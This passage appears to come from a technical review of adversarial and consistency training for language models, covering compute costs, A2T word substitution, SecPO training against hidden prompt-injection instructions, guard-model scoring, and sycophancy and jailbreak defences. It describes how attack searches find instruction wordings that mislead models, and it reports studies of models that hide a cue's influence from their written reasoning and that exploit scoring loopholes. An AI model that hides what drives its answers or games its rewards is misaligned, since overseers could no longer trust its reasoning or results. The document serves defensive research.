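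Each projected gradient step needs one forward and one backward pass, so K steps take about 4KPT operations. Eight steps take 32PT, more than five times as many as an ordinary training step. This number doesn't depend on the size of the ball or how many points the search could have visited.

Latent adversarial training is a form of embedding-space training that perturbs the hidden states at some layer inside the network. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculated how much computation it needs for text classifiers built on language models. In their set-up for Llama 3.1 8B, the perturbation enters at layer 4 of 32. The backward pass of each search step can stop there, so it crosses only 27/32 of the network and takes about 1.7PT. Eight search steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, take 29.5PT.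 Three more forward passes and the parameter update take the remaining 14PT. The total is 167 trillion operations for a text of 512 tokens, about seven times as many as ordinary training needs, and the search accounts for about two-thirds of them.

### Ninety-five trillion versions of one sentence

Word substitution has no such fixed price, because the number of candidates, (M + 1)^N − 1, grows exponentially with the length of the text. A sentence of N = 20 words with M = 4 substitutes each has

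5^20 − 1 = 95,367,431,640,624

versions, and a program that tested 1,000 of them per second would need about 3,000 years. With eight substitutes per word, the number rises to about 1.2 × 10^19.

Attack programs therefore test a tiny fraction of the candidates. A common shortcut is a greedy search, which ranks the words by how much they matter to the model, then goes down the list and keeps the substitute that raises the loss most at each position. For the 20-word sentence, ranking takes about 20 forward passes and the substitutions take at most 80. But a greedy search can miss the worst combination. Suppose the original text has a loss of 0.5, either of two swaps alone lowers it to 0.4, and both together raise it to 2.0. A search that keeps only swaps that raise the loss will never find the pair. More thorough searches can need tens of thousands of forward passes for a single example, according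 to Yoo and Qi.

Free paraphrase has no finite list of wordings to search, so writing and checking each candidate takes compute on top of running the model.

### A2T: making word search affordable

Yoo and Qi designed A2T ("attacking to training") in 2021 to make word-level search fast enough to use during training. It follows the outline of TextFooler but replaces the two parts that take the most computation.

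The first is the ranking of words. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and runs the model again to see how far its confidence in the correct label falls, so a review of 300 words takes 300 forward passes before the first substitution. A2T computes the gradient of the loss with respect to all the word embeddings at once, which takes one forward and one backward pass. It then scores each word by

I(x_i) = ‖∇_(e_i) L‖₁

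where e_i is the embedding of word i and the double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of the entries. A word with the gradient (3, −4) scores 7 and a word with the gradient (0.5, 1) scores 1.5, so the search tries to replace the first word earlier. There is no gradient from one wording to another, but the gradient at the original wording still indicates where to start.

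The check on meaning is the second part that takes a lot of computing. TextFooler compares sentence embeddings from a large encoder that can occupy 9 GB of GPU memory. A2T uses a version of the small language model DistilBERT, which needs about a tenth of the memory and fewer operations. The substitutes come from the counter-fitted vectors, and A2T looks up all the neighbours in advance.

The researchers timed the attacks on 1,000 film reviews. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, TextFooler with gradient ranking took 8,760, and A2T took 5,988. Gradient ranking accounted for most of the time saved.

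Even so, the search needed too much memory to run between training steps, as image researchers do with their attacks. A text attack uses neural networks of its own, such as the sentence encoder, and training BERT already fills much of a GPU's memory, so the attack and the training would not fit on one GPU. A2T therefore attacks the model once before each epoch (a full pass through the training data), saves the altered texts, and trains on them together with the originals. The model keeps changing during the epoch, so the saved texts may no longer be its worst cases by the end.

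In each epoch, A2T alters a number of texts equal to 20% of the training set, or 4,000 for the 20,000 film reviews. At the measured speeds, 4,000 attacks take 6.7 hours with A2T and 19.2 hours with TextFooler, or 20 and 58 hours over the three epochs of adversarial training.

These figures are minimums, because A2T skips reviews on which the attack fails and tries others. Against an ordinarily trained BERT, the attack succeeded on 42.9% of the test reviews. If training reviews are equally easy to attack, 4,000 successes take about 9,300 attempts, or 15.5 hours. Each adversarial example takes longer to find as the defence improves. After A2T training, the attack succeeded on only 12.7% of the test reviews. At that rate, attacking all 20,000 reviews would take 33 hours and yield only about 2,500 altered texts.

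A2T had little effect on clean accuracy. Accuracy rose slightly in six of eight combinations of model and dataset (from 93.97% to 94.49% for BERT on film reviews, for instance) and fell by less than half a percentage point in the other two, both on natural language inference. A variant that took its substitutes from a language model instead of the counter-fitted vectors lowered clean accuracy in all eight, by up to three points. Yoo and Qi suspect that such substitutes often change the meaning, which would put wrong labels into the training data.

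The effect on robustness depended heavily on the test. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT before and after A2T training.

| Attack | Film reviews | Film-review sentences | Natural language inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T's own attack | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| Substitutes proposed by BERT | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
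| Synonyms from WordNet | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| Synonyms from HowNet, another lexical database | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

A2T training helped against every attack on full-length reviews. On single sentences and inference pairs, it helped a lot against A2T's own attack but hardly at all against most others. Some of those attacks allow looser substitutions, so their high success rates partly reflect changes of meaning that no model should resist. Still, a search that uses less computing finds a particular kind of worst case, and the model learns to handle mainly that kind.

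### What the search costs on large models

BERT has about a hundred million parameters, and current language models have billions. Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training with text attacks is often impractical at this scale, so they and many others perturb embeddings instead. MixAT combines the two methods, and its running time is reportedly still comparable to that of perturbing embeddings alone.

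In July 2026, He and colleagues measured the gap by comparing training methods. One of them searches for actual tokens. In each round, it appends ten tokens to each of 200 texts and runs 128 candidate replacements through the model at every iteration of the search. It adds the attacked texts to a pool and trains on the pool for 200 steps before the next round. The other methods included ordinary latent adversarial training and the researchers' own version of it, which needs less computation. The table shows how many trillions of operations each method used per training example, and how often a token-search attack changed a correct classification of a film review after training.

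| Model | Token search | Latent adversarial training | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,750 (58%) | 167 (2%) | 140 (15%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 331 (35%) | 66 (10%) | 39 (26%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 162 (19%) | 29 (14%) | 20 (33%) |

On Llama, token search used 22 times as much compute as latent adversarial training, but on the two smaller models it used only five to six times as much. Part of the difference arises because the Llama run used smaller batches, so each search served half as many training examples and had to be repeated more often.

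Token search, which needs more computation, also gave weaker protection than latent adversarial training on film reviews, even though its training attack resembled the test attack. He and colleagues note that more rounds might have improved it. The order was reversed on a task with very short texts, where ten extra tokens can nearly double the length. There the attack succeeded 4% of the time after token search and 88% after latent adversarial training, so latent adversarial training is not a reliable substitute for token search.

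Their own version saves 29.6% of the operations on average, in two ways. It freezes the language model and trains only a small correction to the hidden states, with at most about 0.02% as many parameters as the model. It also runs the gradient search on a copy of the model without the 25% of certain internal units that matter least to the loss, then applies the resulting perturbation to the full model. With half of these units removed, the perturbations no longer worked on the full model, and the attack on Pythia succeeded 89% of the time.

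The number of operations fell by 16% on Llama and 41% on Qwen, and the attack's success rate rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Measured time per step on Qwen fell by only 13%, but peak memory fell by 74%. For a developer with one modest GPU, the memory saving may matter more than the reduction in operations.

All the text attacks in this comparison insert tokens without changing the original words. He and colleagues excluded attacks that rewrite the whole text, because an attacker who can freely reword a review is not comparable to one who can only add to it. Even their most compute-intensive column therefore omits the compute needed to write and check paraphrases.

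Zhang and colleagues keep the same embedding-space search but change how training uses its results. Ordinary adversarial training averages the losses of all the texts in a batch, while their method weights each text in proportion to exp(loss / c), where c is a number that training can adjust. If two texts have losses of 1 and 3, the second gets 88% of the weight when c is 1, and 55% when c is 10. On the language model Mistral-7B, one version of the method reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44% to 21% with a similar amount of computation.

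Pushing the weights further towards the hardest texts made the model less robust again. With written variants, this weighting would also magnify the effect of wrong labels, as a worst-case search does. The computation needed for searching also limits what researchers can test. These success rates come from only 40 harmful requests because the attacks required so much computation.

### Three budgets

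The costs of robustness training are easy to confuse, because researchers spend computing power on three different things under similar names.

| Budget | Before training | During training | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding-space search | Nothing | K forward and backward passes per example | The worst point found in the ball, which is rarely a text |
| Fixed set of variants | Write and check a few variants per example | No search | Wordings chosen without regard to the current model |
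| Fresh text search | Nothing | Write, check and test many candidates per example | The worst wording found for the current model |

Suppose a developer has 10,000 training texts and trains for three epochs. A fixed set with eight variants per text requires 80,000 paraphrases, written once. A fresh search in each epoch, with 240 candidates per text, requires 7.2 million, or 90 times as many, and the current model has to process all of them. At six cents a rating, human checking would be too expensive at that volume.

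The fixed set takes little computation because it doesn't involve searching for the worst wording. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the wordings of a question. The chance that eight randomly chosen variants include at least one of these is 1 − 0.99^8, or 7.7%, so the small fixed set will usually contain only wordings that the model already gets right. With 240 variants, the chance of including a failure is 91%, and a search that learns from each attempt should do better. Training may also change which wordings the model fails on, and with a fixed set, nobody looks for the new failures.

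Training can still search a fixed set by running all eight stored variants through the current model and using the one with the highest loss. This takes eight forward passes and doesn't require writing new variants, but it finds only the worst of the eight, which may not be the worst possible wording.

Yoo and Qi's experiments on BERT, a small model, compare training with and without a search for wordings that fool the model. Their baseline trained on roughly the same number of back-translated texts as A2T used, without the search. On film reviews, the baseline lowered the success rate of A2T's attack from 42.9% to 33.1%, while A2T training lowered it to 12.7%. On natural language inference, the baseline lowered the rate from 53.3% to 48.3%, while A2T training lowered it to 15.6%. Back-translation therefore gave about a third of A2T's protection on film reviews and about an eighth on natural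 language inference. The test favours A2T, which trained on the same attack, and the attack only replaces single words with synonyms, whereas back-translation produces a much wider range of changes.

Training on a random sample of wordings is enough for the average performance that La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's definition requires, but training a system to withstand attackers takes some kind of search for the worst wording.

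### Fresh text search on a language model

By October 2026, running a fresh search for the worst wording had become feasible for a mid-sized language model. *SecPO* describes training a model to ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads. The right answer stays the same however the attacker words those instructions, so the search doesn't need to check meaning.

For each training example, one commercial language model proposes eight wordings of the hidden instruction. The model being trained responds to each, and a second commercial model scores how far the wording misled the model being trained. The scores guide the next round. After 30 rounds, training uses the most effective of the 240 wordings. With 19,157 examples, one epoch requires about 4.6 million responses from the model being trained.

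For Llama 3.1 8B, this took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. Half of the GPUs only ran the model for the search. The total excludes the computing used to run the two commercial models. The researchers chose this kind of search because it can process many examples in parallel. They had considered gradient-guided token search, but its fastest versions take about one GPU-minute per example, or about 320 GPU-hours for all the examples, before any training.

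They then saved the 19,157 most effective wordings and reused them to train Qwen3.6-27B, a model more than three times as large. Without a search, this training took 56 GPU-hours (seven hours on eight GPUs). A fresh search would have taken about 970 GPU-hours if its computing time grew in proportion to model size.

The table shows the success rates of three attacks not used in training. Two of them try up to 800 wordings per task, and the third uses a language model trained to attack.

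| Model and training | First search attack | Second search attack | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple fixed texts | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Fresh search | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Fresh search and new loss | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, simple fixed texts | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Saved texts from the Llama search | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| Saved texts and new loss | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

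The "new loss" changes the training objective and needs no additional search. With the old loss, the saved texts protected Qwen less well against the two search attacks than the fresh search had protected Llama. Texts fitted to a different model would be expected to protect less well, though the two models also differ. With the new loss, the gap almost disappears. Both models' average scores on six tests of ordinary ability stayed within a percentage point of their earlier levels.

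The saved texts came from a worst-case search, but training on them takes no more computing than training on any other fixed set. One group could therefore reasonably run the search once on a small model, and others could train larger models on the results. So far the evidence covers only one pair of models and only hidden instructions, and models may share more weaknesses to hidden instructions than to ordinary paraphrases.

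### Embedding perturbations compared with written texts

Most of this expense would be unnecessary if perturbing embeddings protected a model against rewording as well as training on written variants does. Two studies from 2026 tested this directly and reached different conclusions.

In their August 2026 work, Liu and colleagues found little difference between perturbing embeddings and training on paraphrases for their detector of malicious instructions, a small classifier on top of a fixed sentence encoder. For the embedding version, they perturbed the 2,048 numbers that describe each malicious sentence with a single gradient step, recomputed for every batch. For the paraphrase version, a language model wrote three paraphrases of each malicious instruction in each of seven styles, and they reused these in every training run.

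They also varied the share of the training loss that came from altered examples. The table shows results for an AI agent that uses the classifier as a filter. Each cell gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, followed by the success rate of an attack that could rewrite its text six times in response to the defence. Without adversarial training, the figures were 57.6% and 8.0%.

| Share of altered examples | Perturbed embeddings | Paraphrases |
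|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 57.7% / 6.6% | 57.1% / 6.6% |
| 1% | 49.4% / 4.2% | 50.5% / 3.8% |
| 5% | 44.0% / 2.1% | 41.7% / 0.0% |
| 10% | 44.0% / 1.9% | 24.6% / 0.0% |

The two methods give different results only at larger doses. At those doses, the paraphrases stop every attack, but the filter also removes so much harmless text that the agent fails at most of its tasks. The best dose varied between applications. Adversarial training reduced usefulness only slightly in banking tasks, but in tasks on the software platform GitHub it reduced usefulness a lot for a small gain in security.

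The similarity of the two methods is encouraging for embedding-space training, but the evidence is narrow. The classifier has only two hidden layers, the encoder never changes, and all the tests were in English. The experiment also compares a gradient search with a fixed set of paraphrases, so it doesn't show what a fresh text search would have added. Unusually, the gradient search takes less compute than the paraphrases. It needs almost none because it passes only through the tiny classifier, while the paraphrases require a language model to write them and the encoder to process each altered document again.

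*SecPO* reports a less favourable result for embeddings on a full language model. The researchers inserted ten adjustable vectors at one of three positions in the hidden instructions given to Llama 3.1 8B and optimised them for five or ten gradient steps. A set of fixed attacks succeeded against the six resulting models 2.2–7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a model trained on simple fixed texts.

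Ten steps always gave better protection than five, but greatly reduced accuracy. In the worst case, accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell to 25.9%, compared with 46.7% after training on fixed texts, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 84.4% to 69.7%. These losses are the strongest evidence against the method, although they come from one model, one loss function and one way of inserting the vectors.

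The security figures are much weaker evidence, because the test used only attacks built from fixed templates, much like the texts in the baseline's training data. Against the baseline, only 1.8% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 85–95% of the attacks that searched for a wording. Training with fresh text search and the same loss cut the success rate of the searching attacks to 24–32%, yet the fixed attacks succeeded slightly more often than against the baseline, at 2.3%. Because the test didn't detect this improvement, it can't establish whether the embedding perturbations brought a similar one. The researchers didn't run the searching attacks against those six models.

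## Choosing the answer the model should give on every variant

Training on a reworded text also requires a target, the output the model should give for it. Classical adversarial training reuses the original text's target, and semantic robustness training can often do the same, but not always.

### Where copying the label stops working

A company that runs a chatbot may have millions of logged questions but no record of the correct answers. A language model can paraphrase these questions as easily as labelled ones, but there is no label to copy to the paraphrases, so the loss has no target y.

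Rewording can also make an existing label wrong. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to rewrite chatbot responses with as few of the original words as possible. The researchers checked 40 of the rewritten responses and accepted 39. The one they rejected answered a prompt with a single correct response, such as the name of a particular country, so it couldn't be reworded and remain correct.

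Most questions to a chatbot, such as how to remove a wine stain, can be answered well in many ways. If training uses one stored reply as the target for ten rewordings of the question, the model learns the exact sentences of that reply along with the advice. A reply that gives the same advice in other words gets a high loss.

### Agreement instead of a label

Consistency training replaces the label with agreement, by training a model to give the same output on a set of related inputs. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a general form of the loss, which in simplified notation is

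E[ d( f_θ(x₁), f_θ(x₂) ) ]

Here x₁ and x₂ are related inputs, such as a question and its paraphrase, f_θ is the model's output or its hidden states, and d measures the distance between the two results.

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive but gives its paraphrase only 0.4. If the review is labelled positive, the usual loss on the paraphrase is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. A consistency loss equal to the absolute difference between the two probabilities is 0.5, and it doesn't require a label. But this loss is also 0.5 if the review is negative. Training could then reduce it by raising the paraphrase's probability to 0.9, which would make a correct answer wrong.

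A classifier that gives every text a score of 0.9 has a consistency loss of zero, whichever distance d measures. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a very similar failure in practice. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered each science question several times, and the answers that agreed with the majority were rewarded. After 846 training steps, the model gave 0 as its final answer to every problem. In one case it correctly worked out 68.4 grams of sucrose and still answered 0. All the samples agreed, so they all earned the full reward. These samples answered a single wording of each question, but rewarding agreement between paraphrases has the same flaw.

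*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), training on majority votes can improve a model at first and then make it collapse. The early gains presumably come from questions on which the most common answer is right. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) shows that a fixed bonus for rare answers can prevent the collapse, but only if the algorithm adds it before a particular rescaling step. Even then, the bonus only keeps other answers available and doesn't indicate which of them is correct.

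For generated text, d has to compare whole replies. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a method that samples several replies to each paraphrase of a question and rewards each reply for its average similarity to the replies to the other paraphrases. It measures similarity with BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences. A model that always wrote the same sentence would earn the maximum similarity reward, so agreement alone can't guarantee a useful reply either. When the true answers are available, the method also rewards accuracy.

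If labels are available, adding a consistency term may help little. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tests this on a model that turns written instructions into robot movements. Before extra training, the model's loss was 0.0002 on an original instruction and 2.68 on a paraphrase. The researchers trained one version on paraphrases, with the original movements as targets, and another the same way but with a consistency term added. With the term, the success rate was 2.8 percentage points higher on the original instructions, 2.0 points lower on paraphrases and 2.4 points lower on wordings held out from training. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero, though 250 trials may be too few to detect an effect of a few points.

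### Five scores and three targets

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos) applies consistency training to guard models. One of these models assigned a safety score of 0.98 to the response "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." and 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." Scores below 0.5 count as unsafe, so the model approved the first refusal and flagged the second.

A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote paraphrases of each response and also filtered out those that changed the meaning, although in the researchers' own test only 64% of the pairs it accepted were valid at its normal setting. The guard model then scored every paraphrase in the set, and training minimised

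L = (1/n) Σ_i | p_i − p̂ |

where p_i is the score of paraphrase i and p̂ is a single target for the whole set. No human label enters the formula, so p̂ has to come from the scores themselves. The study compares three ways to calculate it, which give quite different results for a set with the scores 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95:

- **Mean.** The target is 0.52, which is just on the safe side. Training would push the three low scores up across the threshold.
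- **Median.** The target is 0.30, so the whole set should count as unsafe.
- **Skew-aware.** This method first converts each score to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and finds the three quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃, here −1.10, −0.85 and 2.20. It then computes the skewness (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁), here 0.85. A positive value means that a few scores lie well above the rest, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.25.

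The skew-aware target is the 75th percentile if a few scores lie well below the rest, and a slightly cautious 40th percentile if the scores are roughly symmetric. In the example, a target of 0.25 gives a loss of (0.05 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.65 + 0.70) / 5 = 0.29, nearly all of it from the two high scores.

The skew-aware method assumes that the larger cluster of scores is correct. If the response in the example is harmless, 0.90 and 0.95 were the correct scores, but training lowers them.

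The study covers three families of guard models, each in two sizes. The table shows how often at least one paraphrase flipped the verdict on a response that the model had originally scored between 0.25 and 0.75. It also shows the relative change in accuracy on responses with human safety labels.

| Target | Flip rate, larger models | Accuracy, larger models | Flip rate, smaller models | Accuracy, smaller models |
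|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.3% | – | 59.0% | – |
| Mean | 13.8% | −0.71% | 3.2% | −1.29% |
| Median | 30.6% | −0.60% | 12.0% | −1.46% |
| Skew-aware | 28.7% | +2.75% | 31.7% | +2.36% |

The mean target made the models most consistent and slightly less accurate. The consistency came partly from pushing scores towards "safe", so far that some models no longer gave any paraphrase a confidently unsafe score. Someone who measured only flip rates would have missed this partial collapse towards a constant answer and picked the mean target as the best.

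The skew-aware method raised the larger models' accuracy by 2.75% relative to their earlier accuracy, or about 1.8 percentage points. This is a good result for a method that needs no human labels. It also takes little compute, since it trains only a small add-on to each guard model, on one GPU.

A model can become much more consistent with little gain in accuracy. For the smaller ShieldGemma model, skew-aware training cut the average flip rate from 35.0% to 6.5%, while accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 49.1%. After training, the model rarely changed its verdict when a response was paraphrased, but it was still wrong about just over half of the labelled responses.

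The researchers also tested paraphrases in styles that training had not included, such as legal language and pirate talk. They split the results by whether the model had originally rated the response confidently unsafe, ambiguous or confidently safe, giving 18 flip rates across the six models. Fourteen fell after training, including all six for confidently unsafe responses. Four rose, three of them for confidently safe responses. The larger Granite Guardian model did worst. Among responses it had confidently rated safe, the share for which at least one restyled version flipped the verdict rose from 18.9% before training to 26.9% after. Chatbot users would therefore have more harmless replies blocked because of their style.

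### The model's own answer as the target

A guard model outputs one number, which is easy to average. Language models output text, so Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use the model's answer to an undisturbed prompt as the target. One of the faults they address is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. Output-level consistency training, which they take from earlier work, has four steps:

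1. Take a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question.
2. Let the current model answer it, and store the answer.
3. Add an irrelevant cue to the prompt, such as a remark that the user likes one of the wrong options.
4. Train the model to give the stored answer to the prompt with the cue.

The cue adds something to the question and doesn't reword it, but the procedure would be the same with a paraphrase in step 3.

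Irpan and colleagues also introduce activation-level consistency training, which compares hidden states (the vectors that each layer computes for each token) and ignores the answer. The loss is

E_(t,l) ‖ h_θ,t,l(p_cue) − h_init,t,l(p_clean) ‖²

where h is the hidden state at token t and layer l, p_cue is the prompt with the cue, and the states for the clean prompt come from the model as it was before training. An experiment without any training suggested that this could work. When the researchers overwrote the hidden states of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, with those from the clean prompt, the share of questions on which it resisted the user's wrong suggestion rose from 49% to 86%.

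The activation-level method matches hidden states only on the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, because matching them at every token made the model's behaviour diverge. This works if the cue comes before an unchanged question. A free paraphrase may share almost nothing with the original except the marker that ends the prompt, so the method seems poorly suited to semantic variants.

The table shows results for two models. The first two columns come from training against sycophancy, and the last two from separate training against attacks that disguise harmful requests. "Older answers" means training on stored answers from an earlier model.

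| Model and training | Resists wrong suggestions | General knowledge (MMLU) | Disguised harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, no extra training | 67.8% | 81.4% | 76.4% | 97.1% |
| Older answers | 73.0% | 79.7% | 6.1% | 69.9% |
| Output-level | 79.5% | 82.3% | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| Activation-level | 80.1% | 83.3% | 56.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no extra training | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
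| Older answers | 81.4% | 66.4% | 11.2% | 87.5% |
| Output-level | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation-level | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |

Both methods reduced sycophancy with little effect on general knowledge. Output-level training was far more effective against attacks, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Those requests were written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals.

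### Why fresh answers can be better than stored ones

Developers often reuse stored answers because checking new ones takes work. Irpan and colleagues describe two ways these answers go stale. If the developer changes the rules for how the model should respond, training on the stored answers still teaches the old rules. If the answers came from a weaker model, training on them can make a stronger one less capable. Self-generated targets largely avoid both problems because they come from the current model and reflect the rules it already follows.

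Training on answers from weaker models has had mixed results. In the sycophancy experiment, the stored answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, and training on them cut Gemini's general knowledge score from 90.3% to 66.4%. In the experiment on attacks, the stored answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the previous generation. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more willing to answer harmless requests after training on those answers (87.5%) than after training on its own (73.1%). The age of a stored answer may therefore matter mainly when the model that wrote it was much weaker.

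Self-generated targets repeat the model's mistakes. Gemma 2 2B answered 61% of the general knowledge questions correctly without any cue, so on questions of that difficulty, about four in ten of its own answers would be wrong targets. Training on those wrong targets can teach the model to ignore the user's suggestion, but it then sticks to its own wrong answer.

For harmful requests, the researchers kept only examples in which the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. This filtering is a kind of labelling, because someone first had to decide that refusing was correct. They point out that without such a filter, the method could make a model consistently unsafe.

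### Training on the answers the model gives now

The stored answer in output-level training comes from the model before training, and it stays the same while the model changes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models tend to memorise the surface of such fixed answers. Their on-policy method starts with two copies of the same model. One copy, the student, sees the prompt with the cue and writes an answer. The other, the teacher, never changes and sees only the clean prompt. For each token y_t that the student wrote, training computes

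δ_t = log p_student(y_t | prompt with cue) − log p_teacher(y_t | clean prompt)

where both probabilities also depend on the tokens before y_t. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.1, δ is ln 8, or 2.08, and training makes that token less likely. If the teacher also gives it 0.8, δ is zero and nothing changes. The student then writes new answers for the next step, so the corrections always apply to what it currently does. This also eases the problem of having many good answers, since the student can use any wording that the teacher considers likely.

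Across three models, the models gave the user's wrong suggestion as their final answer in 15.4% of cases before training, 11.2% after output-level training with stored answers, and 8.1% after on-policy training. Accuracy on questions without a cue hardly changed.

The two methods differed more in their side effects. When the researchers used stored answers to train gpt-oss-20b against sycophancy, its scores on three tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following fell by 15 to 35 percentage points. With on-policy training, the scores changed by no more than about seven points. Using stored answers to train the same model against attacks reduced its accuracy on all three tests to single digits, while on-policy training preserved much more. The attack comparison may exaggerate the advantage of on-policy training, because the stored-answer version went through the same small set of prompts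 nine times. Irpan and colleagues went through theirs once and saw no such collapse. But the sycophancy training also used a single pass, so repetition can't explain all of the damage.

On-policy training needs more computing because the student writes new answers at every step. For sycophancy, three on-policy runs took about 48 hours and cost about $50, while six runs with stored answers took about 2.5 hours and cost about $9. Each on-policy run therefore cost roughly 11 times as much. The method also can't help if the teacher gets the clean prompt wrong.

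### Matching how often instead of what

A stored answer to a clean prompt never mentions the cue, since the clean prompt doesn't contain it. Training a model to reproduce that answer also teaches it not to mention the cue. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can stop mentioning a cue that still sways its answer, which the paper calls obfuscation. People who read the model's written reasoning to find out why it answered as it did would then no longer see the cause.

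Their alternative, rate matching, leaves the wording of the response alone and makes only one chosen behaviour consistent, such as picking the option the user suggested. It samples N responses to each version of the prompt and counts how often the behaviour occurs. Each response to the prompt with the cue then earns the reward

r = −(p_cue − p_clean)(T − p_cue)

where T is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if not, and p_cue and p_clean are the shares of responses that show it with and without the cue.

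If the model picks the suggested option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, a response that picks it gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets −0.35 × (−0.40) = +0.14. As the two rates approach each other, the rewards shrink to zero. The model can therefore mention the cue, reason about it and phrase its answer freely, as long as the cue doesn't change how often it picks the option.

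The researchers trained two models on one kind of cue and tested them on that kind and five others. On Llama 3.1 8B, rate matching and output-level training reduced the influence of the five other kinds about equally. On gpt-oss-20b, rate matching reduced it, but output-level training did not, mainly because it made the model more susceptible to one of the five kinds.

When a cue did change the answer, output-level training made the response substantially less likely to mention the cue. This happened in both models, on both familiar and unfamiliar cues. Rate matching caused no significant drop in mentions on any unfamiliar cue, but it did cause one on the familiar cue for gpt-oss-20b, so it doesn't fully remove the problem.

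Rate matching worked with 64 training questions, while output-level training needed about 2,000. But rate matching sampled 128 responses to each of two prompts per question. That made 16,384 responses, eight times as many as the 2,048 stored answers that output-level training used. Rate matching suits a developer who has few questions and plenty of computing power.

### When the clean answer already contains the fault

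All these methods rely on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. Africa and Mani tested what happens when it doesn't. They trained 108 versions of open language models to each have one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table shows how the two methods that Irpan and colleagues studied changed the rate of each fault, in percentage points.

| Fault | Activation-level | Output-level |
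|---|---|---|
| Exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad examples | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a misleading keyword | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Sycophancy rose in this experiment, whereas Irpan and colleagues found an improvement, because the models started out different. Theirs usually gave good answers to clean prompts. The models in this experiment were already sycophantic, so training them on their own answers often copied the fault to more prompts. The increase is less certain for the output-level runs, since sycophancy fell in 35% of them.

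Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes faults that vary from prompt to prompt and strengthens those that take a stable form. They found that sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of agreement and praise, while attempts to exploit loopholes took many forms. Their explanation is plausible, but loophole exploitation also fell by 7.1 points, and sycophancy barely changed, in a control experiment that trained models on one of their own answers per prompt without selecting for or enforcing agreement. Some of the benefit therefore comes from training on self-generated text in general, and the increase in sycophancy seems to come from the consistency methods.

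The risk that consistency training will entrench a fault is smaller for models already trained to follow instructions. It raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in an untuned Llama 3.1 model but had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned version. The experiment used artificial faults, so it shows that consistency training can entrench a fault, but not how often this happens in deployed models.

### Is consistency a good goal in itself?

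In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency much more broadly. Their main reason is that some faults can't be seen in any single answer. A sycophantic reply can look reasonable until someone compares it with the reply to a user who holds the opposite opinion. They also argue that checking whether two answers are consistent is easier than writing the right answer, so language models could do much of the checking.

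The framework also covers input changes that should alter the output in a known way, written as f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)). If g negates a film review, for instance, g′ reverses the sentiment label. This could in principle prevent the excessive invariance that comes from training only on paraphrases, although someone still has to specify g′ for each kind of change.

The obvious objection is that consistency is not correctness, and the constant answer is its extreme case. Pres and colleagues accept this and combine consistency with an ordinary training loss. In slightly adapted notation, one version of their objective minimises

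L(θ) + λ · P(inconsistent)

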